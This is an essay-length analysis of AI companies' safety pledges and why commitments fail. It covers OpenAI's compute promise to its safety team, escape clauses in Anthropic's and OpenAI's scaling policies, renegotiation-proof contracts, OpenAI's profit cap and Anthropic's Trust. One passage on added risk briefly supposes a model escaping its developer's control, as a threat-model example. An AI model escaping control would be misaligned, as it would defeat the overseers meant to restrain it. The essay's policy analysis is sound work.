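About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to a summary on daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. By May 2024, both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and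 Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the computing power arriving in the fourth year. On that last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little by May 2024 and still have been on schedule. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, 20% of the original amount would be 2% of the new total.

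Only people inside OpenAI could see how much the team was getting, and Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares they had already earned. At the time, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back those shares if they criticised the company. Such a term can keep people quiet even if it is never enforced. Chief executive Sam Altman said that he hadn't known about it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

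OpenAI did lose staff. At least six other safety researchers had left in the months before Kahn's article, and Fortune (2024) reported more departures that August, including the co-founder John Schulman. We can't say how many of them left because of the broken pledge. Goldman (2024) reports that Leike ended his public resignation posts by telling the remaining employees that he was counting on them to change the company's culture. But when the people who care most about a pledge leave, the company has fewer employees who will object to the next breach.

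According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to get it computing power, and he lost that influence after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Most of the sources said the problems got worse after that, though one said they had been there from the start. If the majority is right, the pledge had depended more on one senior ally than on the fact that it was public.

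### Who could punish an AI company

| Audience | What they can observe | What they can do | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Test results, budgets, deadlines | Object, resign, talk to reporters | They own shares and have signed confidentiality agreements |
| Recruits | Published policies, accounts by former staff | Work elsewhere | The pay is high and the inside story is hard to check |
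| Customers | The product and its published safety report | Change supplier | They want the new model |
| Investors | Financial results, private briefings | Withhold money, press for new leadership | They may profit from the breach |
| Legislators | Published documents, testimony | Hold hearings, pass laws | They are slow and often disagree |

The people best placed to notice a breach often have a financial reason to overlook it. Investors could even reward a breach. If their approval of an early release at Larkfield were worth another $60 million to the company, the gain would rise to $110 million, and the precise pledge would fail too.

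Outside evaluators could close part of the gap between what staff know and what everyone else knows. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to give such evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI backed a bill in Congress that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warns that evaluators alone can't change what companies do. She also wants channels for telling outsiders about failed checks, and a requirement to fix the faults. An evaluator makes a breach easier to notice, but someone else still has to impose a penalty, and a law could do that more reliably than public opinion.

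### Should every revision cost something?

Critics of heavy penalties are right that a company can avoid breaking a pledge by never making one. Wang and her co-authors scored only the companies that had signed, so a company that had refused would not appear in their ranking. Leaders in international crises already protect themselves by staying vague, and lawyers can keep a company's pledges vague for the same reason.

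The larger the penalty for breaking a pledge, the more a company gains from wording the pledge vaguely. If Larkfield stands to lose $200 million and there is a 60% chance that people notice a breach, wording that makes them ten percentage points less likely to agree that the pledge was broken saves Larkfield $12 million on average. If it stands to lose $1 billion, the same wording saves $60 million. A larger penalty also gives staff more reason to conclude that the model never reached the limit, which is the pressure Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

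Some revisions are also plainly right. Snyder and Borghard mention that the Reagan administration backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after realising that the Soviet Union wasn't sending fighter aircraft there. Punishing a government for that would make no sense, and a government that expected punishment might hide the mistake.

However, if companies face no penalty for breaking a pledge, Larkfield's reckless rival can sign the most precise pledge available and still gain the $30 million in goodwill. Penalties may lead companies to promise less, but that is not much of a loss when the promises they drop are ones they would have broken, and outsiders then at least know which companies have committed to nothing.

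I think the reply is right about a company that drops a limit after its own model has exceeded it. The objection is stronger when a company changes the rule for future models, before it has their results, and publishes reasons that others can check. Punishing both equally would be a mistake. The surveys suggest that the public is more lenient with leaders who cite new information, but the respondents could not check whether the information was true, so a false excuse would probably have worked as well as an honest one. Larkfield could make its excuses easier to check by stating in January which discoveries would justify raising the limit, and who would have to confirm them.

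## Escape clauses and emergency exceptions

An escape clause is a term in a commitment that states when its makers may set it aside. Larkfield's executives add one if they write down in January which discoveries would let them raise the limit. This can strengthen the limit, because people often don't believe a promise that allows no exceptions. Suppose Larkfield vows never to release a model that completes ten break-ins. Criminals then use a rival's model to attack hospitals, and a Larkfield model covered by the vow turns out to be the best tool for finding the hospitals' weaknesses before the criminals do. Most people would expect Larkfield to break the vow. If it did, they couldn't tell whether it had made one justified exception or abandoned the limit, because the vow didn't say what would count as an emergency.

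### Putting a price on the exit

The economist Susanne Lohmann worked out an escape clause for central banks in 1992. A government that wants more jobs has a reason to allow more inflation than it promised. Firms and workers foresee this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff had suggested handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. But such a banker does too little when a severe shock, such as a jump in oil prices, puts many people out of work.

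In Lohmann's model, the government can override the banker, but it suffers a fixed penalty for doing so, such as political embarrassment. After a small shock, an override isn't worth the penalty, so the banker does what he thinks best. After a severe shock, an override would be worth it, and the banker knows this, so he gives way just enough that the government no longer gains by overriding him. An escape clause can therefore affect decisions even if it is never used, because the possibility of an override changes what the banker does.

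New Zealand's 1989 central-bank law had an escape clause that let the government replace the bank's inflation objective for up to a year at a time, but only through a public order.

The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner applied similar reasoning to trade agreements in 2001. In an invented example of their argument, an agreement is worth 60 to a government, which loses all of it if it breaks the agreement outright. A forbidden steel tariff is worth 30 to the government under ordinary lobbying by steelmakers, but would be worth 100 if the steel industry were collapsing.

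| Price of using the clause | Ordinary lobbying (30) | Collapsing industry (100) |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | Keeps the agreement | Breaks it and loses 60 |
| 10 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 40 | Keeps the agreement | Uses the clause |
| 80 | Keeps the agreement | Breaks it and loses 60 |

The clause works as intended only if its price is between 30 and 60. At a lower price, the government uses the clause whenever steelmakers complain, and at a higher price, breaking the agreement is cheaper. Rosendorff and Milner argue that a well-priced clause makes governments more willing to sign and helps the agreement last, because no government knows in advance how severe its own shocks will be.

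### What a price can't do

A price works here because the government knows what the tariff is worth to it. If it pays 40, others can infer that the tariff is worth more than 40 to it without having to inspect the steel industry.

Larkfield's executives may not know what a release is worth. In the earlier example of biased judgement, releasing a safe model gains 6 on balance and releasing a dangerous one loses 30. Executives who mistake a dangerous model for a safe one expect to gain 6 from it too, so no price for an exception will let through only the safe model. They will buy the exception for both models if the price is 5 and for neither if it is 7.

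Making the company pay after an accident has the same weakness, since executives who think the model is safe don't expect to pay. Compulsory insurance might do better, because an insurer with its own money at stake would judge the model's safety independently. But no insurer could cover a catastrophe that cost more than its assets.

So a penalty deters only executives who know that the model is over the limit. If they wrongly believe it is within the limit, Larkfield needs someone else to decide whether the exception applies.

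### Designing an exception

The Roman Republic separated the people who declared an emergency from the person who received the extra powers. The Senate asked for a dictator, a consul named one, and he served for no more than six months. Larkfield could let its executives request an exception but leave the decision to the outside reviewer.

An outside judge can be too slow, though. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a government restrict imports temporarily if a surge is seriously harming a domestic industry. The United States used this exception to impose steel tariffs in March 2002. WTO judges ruled that it had not met the conditions, and President Bush withdrew the tariffs in December 2003, after about 20 months. Larkfield would be safer if an exception took effect only after the reviewer approved it, as long as the reviewer could answer within days.

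In a 2004 article, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to renew each time. The executive could act alone for a week or two. After that, a simple majority of the legislature could extend the powers for about two months, then 60% for the next two, 70% for the two after that, and 80% from then on. A small minority could therefore end an emergency after its cause had passed. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which the first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60%.

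Requiring a larger majority helps less when everyone makes the same mistake. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times, mostly by large majorities, so requiring a larger majority for each extension might not have ended it much sooner. Similarly, suppose each of Larkfield's five executives has a 30% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If they err independently, at least three will do so about 16% of the time, and all five only about 0.2% of the time. If they all accept or all reject the same argument about outdated software, the chance is 30% whatever majority the rule requires.

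Automatic expiry helps because the exception ends unless someone argues for continuing it, so nobody needs the courage to end it. It suits a model that customers can use only through Larkfield's servers, since the company can switch the model off after 30 days. It is useless if Larkfield publishes the model's files, because the company can't get the copies back.

Compensation can make an exception costly and help the people the exception hurts. Under WTO rules, a government that restricts imports is supposed to offer the affected exporters something in return, and they can sometimes retaliate if it doesn't. Ackerman wanted the state to compensate innocent people detained during an emergency. Larkfield's customers would benefit from an early release, while the possible victims of the break-ins might never have heard of the company, so any payment should go towards protecting those victims.

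### When governments announce their exceptions

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend, or "derogate from", some of the rights it protects during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state must proclaim the emergency, do only what the situation strictly requires, and promptly tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which rights it has suspended and why. It may never suspend certain rights, such as the right not to be tortured.

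In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss study derogations from human rights treaties between 1976 and 2007. They report that most states that formally derogate have voters and courts that can hold the government to account. They argue that derogating gives such a government time and lets it tell voters and judges that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. A government that voters and courts can't hold to account gains little by announcing an exception.

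Even accountable governments often restrict rights in an emergency without formally declaring an exception. During the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, only ten of the Council of Europe's 47 members gave notice that they were derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights, though most of the others also restricted movement and gatherings. Some of those other governments may have thought the convention's ordinary limits on rights already allowed their restrictions.

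We can't tell from the evidence whether derogation clauses reduce abuses, because the states that use them differ in many other ways from those that don't. The evidence does suggest that a company will announce an exception only if someone would punish it for an unannounced breach.

### What if a rival is reckless?

Most escape clauses in frontier safety frameworks concern competitors. A company may fear that if it pauses, a less careful one will take the lead and the world will be no safer.

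METR's 2023 introduction to responsible scaling policies, quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, suggested that a company might continue despite its policy if it believed that other developers' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and state authorities that it was using this clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

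Anthropic wrote a narrower clause into the main text of its first policy, in September 2023. The company said it could "envisage a substantial loosening" of its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. It rejected a broader excuse in a footnote elsewhere in the policy, saying it would not count rivals' models when measuring how much risk its own model added, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom".

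According to IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares company policy with government guidance, the policy mentioned communicating with governments only in this narrow case. That was a gap, because a government might need to hear about a dangerous model well before anyone declared an extreme emergency.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, had a much broader clause in a footnote. The clause no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Its stated reason was that it would then add only a small amount of risk. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and to invest significantly in persuading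 the US government to regulate.

OpenAI added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That last condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to a competitor's level, but it requires little if the competitor has none.

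Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the footnote in February with an appendix on competitors, which covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads the field with a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
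- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. In the February version, it meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and it acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define precisely. Both promises to delay may therefore have the same ambiguity as the company's earlier thresholds.

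The appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay in the situation that worried METR, where a careless rival is close behind, but Anthropic may still choose to wait. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

| Clause | Who decides | On what evidence | Who must hear about it |
|---|---|---|---|
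| METR's proposal, 2023 | The company | Its belief that rivals pose unacceptable risks and that it has tried everything else | Staff, board and state authorities |
| Anthropic, 2023 | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | An extreme emergency | Governments, and the public where possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | The board, after consulting the Trust | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | The public, through the revised policy, and the US government |
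| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Rigorous confirmation of the rival's release, and a judgement that overall risk won't meaningfully rise | The public |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy; also the board and the Trust if rivals' risks play a major role in the decision | Anthropic's best judgement about its rivals | The public, through a Risk Report that may leave out sensitive details |

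None of these clauses lets an outsider decide whether the exception applies, though the Trust's role comes closest. Under the 2026 policy, the Trust, which Anthropic calls an external body, must explicitly approve a Risk Report when the decision to go ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing. Since April 2026, it has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer. If the Trust used these powers, it could provide a judgement separate from the company's, which a penalty for using the exception can't do, though Anthropic still writes the report.

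### How small is the added risk?

The 2024 footnote assumes that once one developer has created a danger, a second adds little to it. Whether this is true depends on the danger. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10% chance of catastrophe over the next year. If the danger is that terrorists will use it to make a weapon, a second unprotected model may add almost nothing, because they can already use the first. But if the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control, the second model could escape too. If it carries an independent 10% risk, the total rises to 19%.

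Companies can also make this argument in turn, so that once a second has lowered its safeguards, a third can point to two rivals with weak ones. OpenAI's clause partly prevents this by requiring safeguards better than the rival's, while Anthropic's 2024 clause set no such minimum.

### Why Anthropic didn't invoke its clause

By early 2026, Anthropic expected that it might soon have to choose between pausing alone and using the 2024 clause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that keeping the old policy until Anthropic faced that choice would not obviously have been wrong, but he gives three reasons against it.

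Staff would have had two incompatible plans, one for making the risk very low and one for what they could realistically achieve. Anthropic would have had to tell them loudly to follow the second, which would have undermined much of the benefit of keeping the first. Karnofsky also doubts that invoking the clause would have alarmed anyone, because he expected the evidence to be quite ambiguous. If nobody reacted, other developers would have learned that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

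The last reason is weaker than the others, because rivals could learn much the same from a rewrite. Invoking the clause would at least have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall danger when it lowered its protections, and changing the policy first let it avoid doing so then. As in the trade example, a party will accept the burden of using an escape clause only if rewriting the agreement would be more burdensome. Rewriting the policy still took effort, however. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year.

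Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, compare three options:

1. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and actually paused. It would then have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research.
2. It could have kept the commitment and invoked the clause. That would have given it an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.
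3. It could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures, such as the Risk Reports.

They prefer the third, on the grounds that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep.

The objection to the second option also partly applies to the third. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic can still justify going ahead by pointing to the risks that rivals create, so it still gains from making its own contribution to the risk look small. But if it relies on this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must disclose more of its reasoning, including how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

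The rewrite also changed the effect of uncertainty about competitors' safeguards, which used to be a reason for Anthropic to keep its stronger safeguards and is now a reason not to require them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and adds stronger ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have, or even what their unreleased models can do.

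## Why commitments collapse when every party wants out

Anthropic rewrote its policy without invoking the escape clause, and no outsider had the power to hold it to the old text. Any commitment can end this way, without a breach or an exception, if everyone entitled to enforce it agrees to drop it. A person who makes a promise only to himself can drop it without anyone else's agreement.

### Promises to oneself

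Thomas Hobbes described the problem in *Leviathan* (1651), where he was writing about rulers. A sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, so Hobbes thought the law had never really restrained him: "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer turned this into a general argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out in three premises:

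1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and release A.
3. Nobody can release himself from an obligation.

The first two premises imply that someone who owed himself a duty could release himself from it, which the third rules out. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself, and that a person who "promises himself" to spend less time on his phone is only stating a firm intention.

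Connie Rosati rejects the third premise. If you promise a friend a lift, she could release you at any moment, but until she does, you still have to drive her. In the same way, someone who has made himself a promise is bound until he releases himself. The logic seems right, but you need your friend's consent to get out of the drive, whereas the phone user can release himself while reaching for the phone.

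Paul Schofield avoids this problem by treating the future self almost as another person. A young smoker owes it to his older self not to give him lung cancer, and he can't waive that duty now because he doesn't yet see things from the older man's point of view. Critics reply that this argument also seems to forbid a painful operation next month that prevents more pain later. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, adds that our choices affect what our later selves will care about. Someone who skips work on a paper may regret missing the deadline, but if he had done the work, he might have grown tired of the paper and stopped caring about the deadline.

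Schaab prefers to argue that releasing oneself from a duty is harder than it looks. Schaab draws on Yuliya Kanygina, who compares a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado with a leading scientist who does it after careful thought. Kanygina thinks only the scientist has released herself from the duty not to harm herself. Since attempts at self-release often fail, Schaab thinks Schofield's comparison of a person who can waive his own duties to a detainee with the keys to her own handcuffs is a poor one.

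This may show that a promise to oneself can create a real obligation, but it is less useful to someone who distrusts his later judgement, because he will use that judgement to decide whether he has thought carefully enough. Larkfield's executives would sincerely say they had. Thomas Hill allows people to release themselves when unexpected information favours doing so, and the executives would say the outdated software was such information.

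People make these promises anyway. *Bound* (Emens, 2025), a study of "contracts" that nobody intends to take to court, includes some that people sign with themselves to support a change in their lives. Emens also cites research by J.J. Prescott and Evan Starr on employees who had agreed not to join a competitor. Many said they would still take the agreement into account after learning that it was unenforceable. So people can feel bound by a promise that nobody can enforce, although these employees had made theirs to someone else.

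### Penalties that both sides would rather waive

Adding a second party solves Hobbes's problem only if that party would refuse to release the first. Economists began to take this seriously in the 1980s, when they noticed that many contracts meant as commitments gave both sides a reason to cancel them.

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a rival out of its market. Suppose the contract requires the firm to produce so much that any newcomer would face ruinously low prices. If the rival enters anyway, overproducing only hurts the firm and its workers, so they agree to cut back. The rival can foresee this, so the contract doesn't deter it. A large factory might deter it, because, as *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) points out, firms can easily undo a contract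 but not a capital investment.

The contract can still work if one side knows something the other doesn't. Workers who can't see how well the firm's products are selling may suspect that a request to cut production is a trick, and refuse it. Dewatripont notes that such ignorance usually makes contracting parties worse off, but here it can help them.

A similar problem affects pay. Suppose a manager will get $100,000 if a project succeeds and nothing if it fails, and hard work gives it an 80% chance of success. His pay is worth $80,000 on average, but he dislikes risk and would accept a guaranteed $70,000. Once he has done the work, and before anyone knows the result, the owner can offer him the $70,000. She saves $10,000 on average and he no longer bears the risk. But if she can't see how hard he worked, and he expects the offer from the start, he has no reason to work hard.

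Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, show that under these conditions the owner can't make sure the manager works hard. The best she can do is offer a choice of safer and riskier pay schemes, and he works hard only some of the time. The result depends on who proposes the new deal. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, cites two later papers in which the original contract survives if the manager makes the offer.

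The Hungarian economist János Kornai found the same weakness in socialist economies. State-owned firms were supposed to cover their costs, but the state kept rescuing those that didn't, and their managers came to rely on it. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint, and Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin modelled it in 1995. In an invented example of the mechanism, a bank lends 100 to a factory that turns out to need another 100, and the finished factory will repay 150 in total. The bank would not have agreed at the start to lend 200 and get back 150, but once the first 100 is spent, lending another 100 brings in 150, so the bank lends it. A manager who knows this will apply for the loan even if he expects the project to overrun.

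Dewatripont and Maskin suggested that spreading credit among many small lenders could make a threat to stop lending believable, because the first lender couldn't afford the second loan. A board that lets its company train an expensive model before the safeguards are ready is in the same position as a bank that has already made the first loan. By the time the board decides whether to release the model, the company has already spent the money on training, and only the revenue is left to consider.

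### A punishment the victim wants to carry out

Ann and Ben share a flat, and every week each of them either cleans or shirks. Their payoffs come from an exercise in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, lecture notes by the economist Debraj Ray (2006).

| | Ben cleans | Ben shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cleans | 2 each | Ann 0, Ben 3 |
| Ann shirks | Ann 3, Ben 0 | 1 each |

In any single week, each person does better by shirking, whatever the other does. They could try to prevent this by agreeing that if either ever shirks, neither will clean again. If Ann then shirked, she would gain 1 this week and lose 1 in every later week.

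But suppose Ann shirks anyway. If they carry out the threat, both get 1 a week from then on, and if they overlook it, both get 2. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, think it implausible that people who can still talk to each other would choose the punishment. Ann can work this out beforehand, so she shirks, gets 3, and expects Ben to forgive her. As Ray explains, the threat would work if the two could agree on it at the start and then stop talking. Odysseus and his crew met this condition because the men had wax in their ears and he couldn't negotiate with them.

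If Ann shirks, a better punishment is for her to clean alone the following week while Ben rests, after which they go back to sharing. If she refuses, Ben doesn't clean either, and she still owes him the week.

| What Ann does | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Each later week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cleans | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shirks, then cleans alone | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shirks, refuses for a week, then cleans alone | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

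Let δ be how much next week matters to her compared with this week. Shirking in week 1 gains her 1 and loses her 2 a week later, so she doesn't come out ahead if 2δ is at least 1, that is, if δ is at least one half. Refusing the punishment in week 2 has the same gain and the same delayed loss, so the same condition applies.

Ben gets 3 in the week that Ann cleans alone, more than the 2 he would get by forgiving her. Since they would never both prefer to drop the punishment, the arrangement is renegotiation-proof. It needs a δ of one half to work, the same as the threat never to clean again. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin credit Eric van Damme with showing that cooperation can survive renegotiation in this kind of game, contrary to what one of them had claimed in early notes.

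Their general result is, roughly, that an agreement between patient players can survive renegotiation if there is a suitable punishment for each of them. The punishment must leave the offender with less than he normally gets, even if he responds to it as well as he can, and must give the other player at least as much as usual. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The flatmates' case doesn't depend on the proof, since we can check it by hand.

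In some relationships, no such punishment is possible. If two firms secretly fix prices and one undercuts the other, the other can retaliate only by cutting its own prices. Farrell and Maskin calculate that, in a simple market, the firms can keep the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least about 32% of it. A firm with a smaller share has so little to lose that punishing it would leave the other firm with less than it normally earns.

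The flatmates' arrangement also works only if they keep living together, because Ben can't collect what Ann owes if she moves out after shirking. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) lists similar requirements for deals between great powers, including that each side can observe the other and that no single breach is decisive.

Because Ben enjoys his week off, he has a reason to decide that Ann didn't clean properly. A person who gains from enforcement tends to see breaches that aren't there, for the same reason that Larkfield's executives tend to miss real ones. So Ann and Ben should agree on what counts as clean, or let a neighbour judge, while Ben keeps the right to collect.

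### Who has to hold the power

A commitment is safest when someone who gains from enforcing it has the power to do so, but the other parties may be able to pay that person to let them out of it. Suppose again that releasing a model over the limit is worth $50 million to Larkfield, which has signed one of three contracts.

| What the contract says | What happens when Larkfield wants to release |
|---|---|
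| Its cloud supplier must cut off its computing for a month, costing Larkfield $80 million and the supplier $20 million | Both gain by ignoring the contract |
| Larkfield must pay $80 million to a charity that has no other stake in the release | The charity agrees to accept $30 million instead |
| A group of hospitals, which expects $70 million of damage from break-ins, can forbid the release | No price suits both sides |

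The charity is a poor enforcer because it has reason to accept less than the $80 million it would gain from a breach. Larkfield won't release the model if it must pay that much, so the charity would get nothing. If they agree on $30 million instead, Larkfield gains $20 million and the charity gains $30 million. Schelling's house buyer had the same problem, since the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. The hospitals would refuse such a deal because the release would cost them more than Larkfield could afford to pay.

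Whoever has the power to waive a commitment should lose more from a breach than everyone else would gain, or have some other reason not to sell the waiver. This is hard to arrange for AI because the likely victims of an accident are mostly strangers who have no contract with the parties. Someone has to act for them, and that person usually won't share their losses.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns at 100 times the investment for the first investors and less for later ones. Anything above the caps was to go to the non-profit, so that if AI made OpenAI extremely rich, most of the money would benefit humanity.

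OpenAI had removed the cap by the end of October 2025, when it completed a restructuring that gave investors and staff ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the caps had allowed investors and staff a total of $1 trillion. Leaving out the right to extra shares, the non-profit would compare the two arrangements like this:

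| Total to share out | Non-profit's part under the caps | Non-profit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

OpenAI's non-profit gave up most of its claim to a huge but unlikely fortune in exchange for a large immediate stake. Its directors could honestly have thought this a good bargain. Investors wanted the change too, and SoftBank could have cut a planned investment of up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025. The public, which wasn't a party to the deal, stood to lose in the extreme case that the profit cap was written for.

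The attorneys general of California and Delaware came closest to representing the public, because they oversee charities and could have sued. OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have taken control of the business away from the non-profit. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. The final terms also required directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding safety questions. OpenAI still removed its cap on investors' returns. The officials' power to sue seems to have protected the terms they insisted on, and they seem to have been willing to give up the cap.

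Elon Musk, an early donor, also sued. He had a strong reason to object, since he runs a competing AI company, but he needed a court to block the restructuring. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to do so while his case continued.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to solve the problem in advance by giving power to people who don't get richer when its share price rises. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors, now four of the seven. The trustees own no part of the company and choose their own successors.

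This protects the trustees from the executives' bias, but it doesn't give them the hospitals' motive. A trustee who allows a dangerous release instead of blocking it loses only his reputation and a clear conscience. Those can matter a lot to some trustees, but they are weaker protection against one who is busy, badly informed or reluctant to quarrel with people he likes.

The Trust's main power, electing directors, takes time to have an effect. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, its policy required the board to consult the Trust about changes, but not to get its consent. The Trust could have argued against the change and eventually replaced the directors it elects, but it had no direct right to keep the old text in force.

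| Who might have objected | What they could do | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board | Refuse the restructuring | It gained a large stake at once |
| The attorneys general | Sue, or set conditions | They had won other protections |
| Anthropic's Trust | Advise, and later replace directors | Trustees gain nothing by enforcing the policy |
| Staff at either company | Object or resign | Many own shares |
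| The public | Complain | Few people follow changes to company documents |

The parties can also change the Trust itself. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. If that provision still applies after the stock market listing, the founders' 50.1% of the vote probably lets them block such a change, but they would need other shareholders' votes to pass one. The Trust is therefore safest while the founders support it, and their support may be weakest when the Trust blocks something they want to do.

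### When everyone is right to want out

Sometimes all the parties want to drop a commitment because it was a mistake. Suppose Larkfield promises the hospitals that every model will use a particular safety filter, and researchers then discover that the filter leaks patients' records. Nobody should have to keep using it. A ban on renegotiation would also sacrifice a real benefit in Fudenberg and Tirole's example, because the manager is better off without the risk once he has done his work.

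Giving the hospitals the power to enforce the promise works fairly well for the filter. They wanted the filter because it protected them, and now that it harms them, they will release Larkfield. They might demand a payment first, which is a drawback of giving anyone a veto. But their consent is good evidence of a mistake because they would suffer if a filter worth keeping were removed, whereas the cloud supplier's consent would be very weak evidence.

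Sam Altman wrote in May 2025 that OpenAI's cap had made sense when one AI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many successful AI companies. This change is relevant, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he drew. The first investors' cap would have taken effect only after a hundredfold return, which is less likely if OpenAI has to share the market, so keeping that cap would probably have cost those investors little. He has a better case for the lower caps on later investors, who were being asked for far more money and might have refused.

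What people have learned when they ask to be released also matters. Forethought points out that some agreements, such as insurance against lightning, are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. An insurer who wants to cancel after the house burns down has learned that he lost, but that doesn't make the policy a bad idea. Forethought also warns that early agreements about AI could be rash, and suggests working out in advance what would make them void. For Larkfield's filter, the contract could say that a confirmed leak of patients' records ends the obligation, and let the hospitals choose who confirms it.

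## What AI companies promised and what they did

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because it had come to think the commitment was badly designed, but many outsiders had understood it as a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to keep it.

### Two years under the pause commitment

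The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. ASL-3 required protection against people with modest resources and expertise who wanted help making chemical or biological weapons. If Anthropic became able to build stronger models before it could put the required safeguards in place, it had to pause training or delay release until it could.

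Anthropic left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined. It expected some of the safeguards for those levels to be difficult or impossible for a single company to provide, and hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time they were needed.

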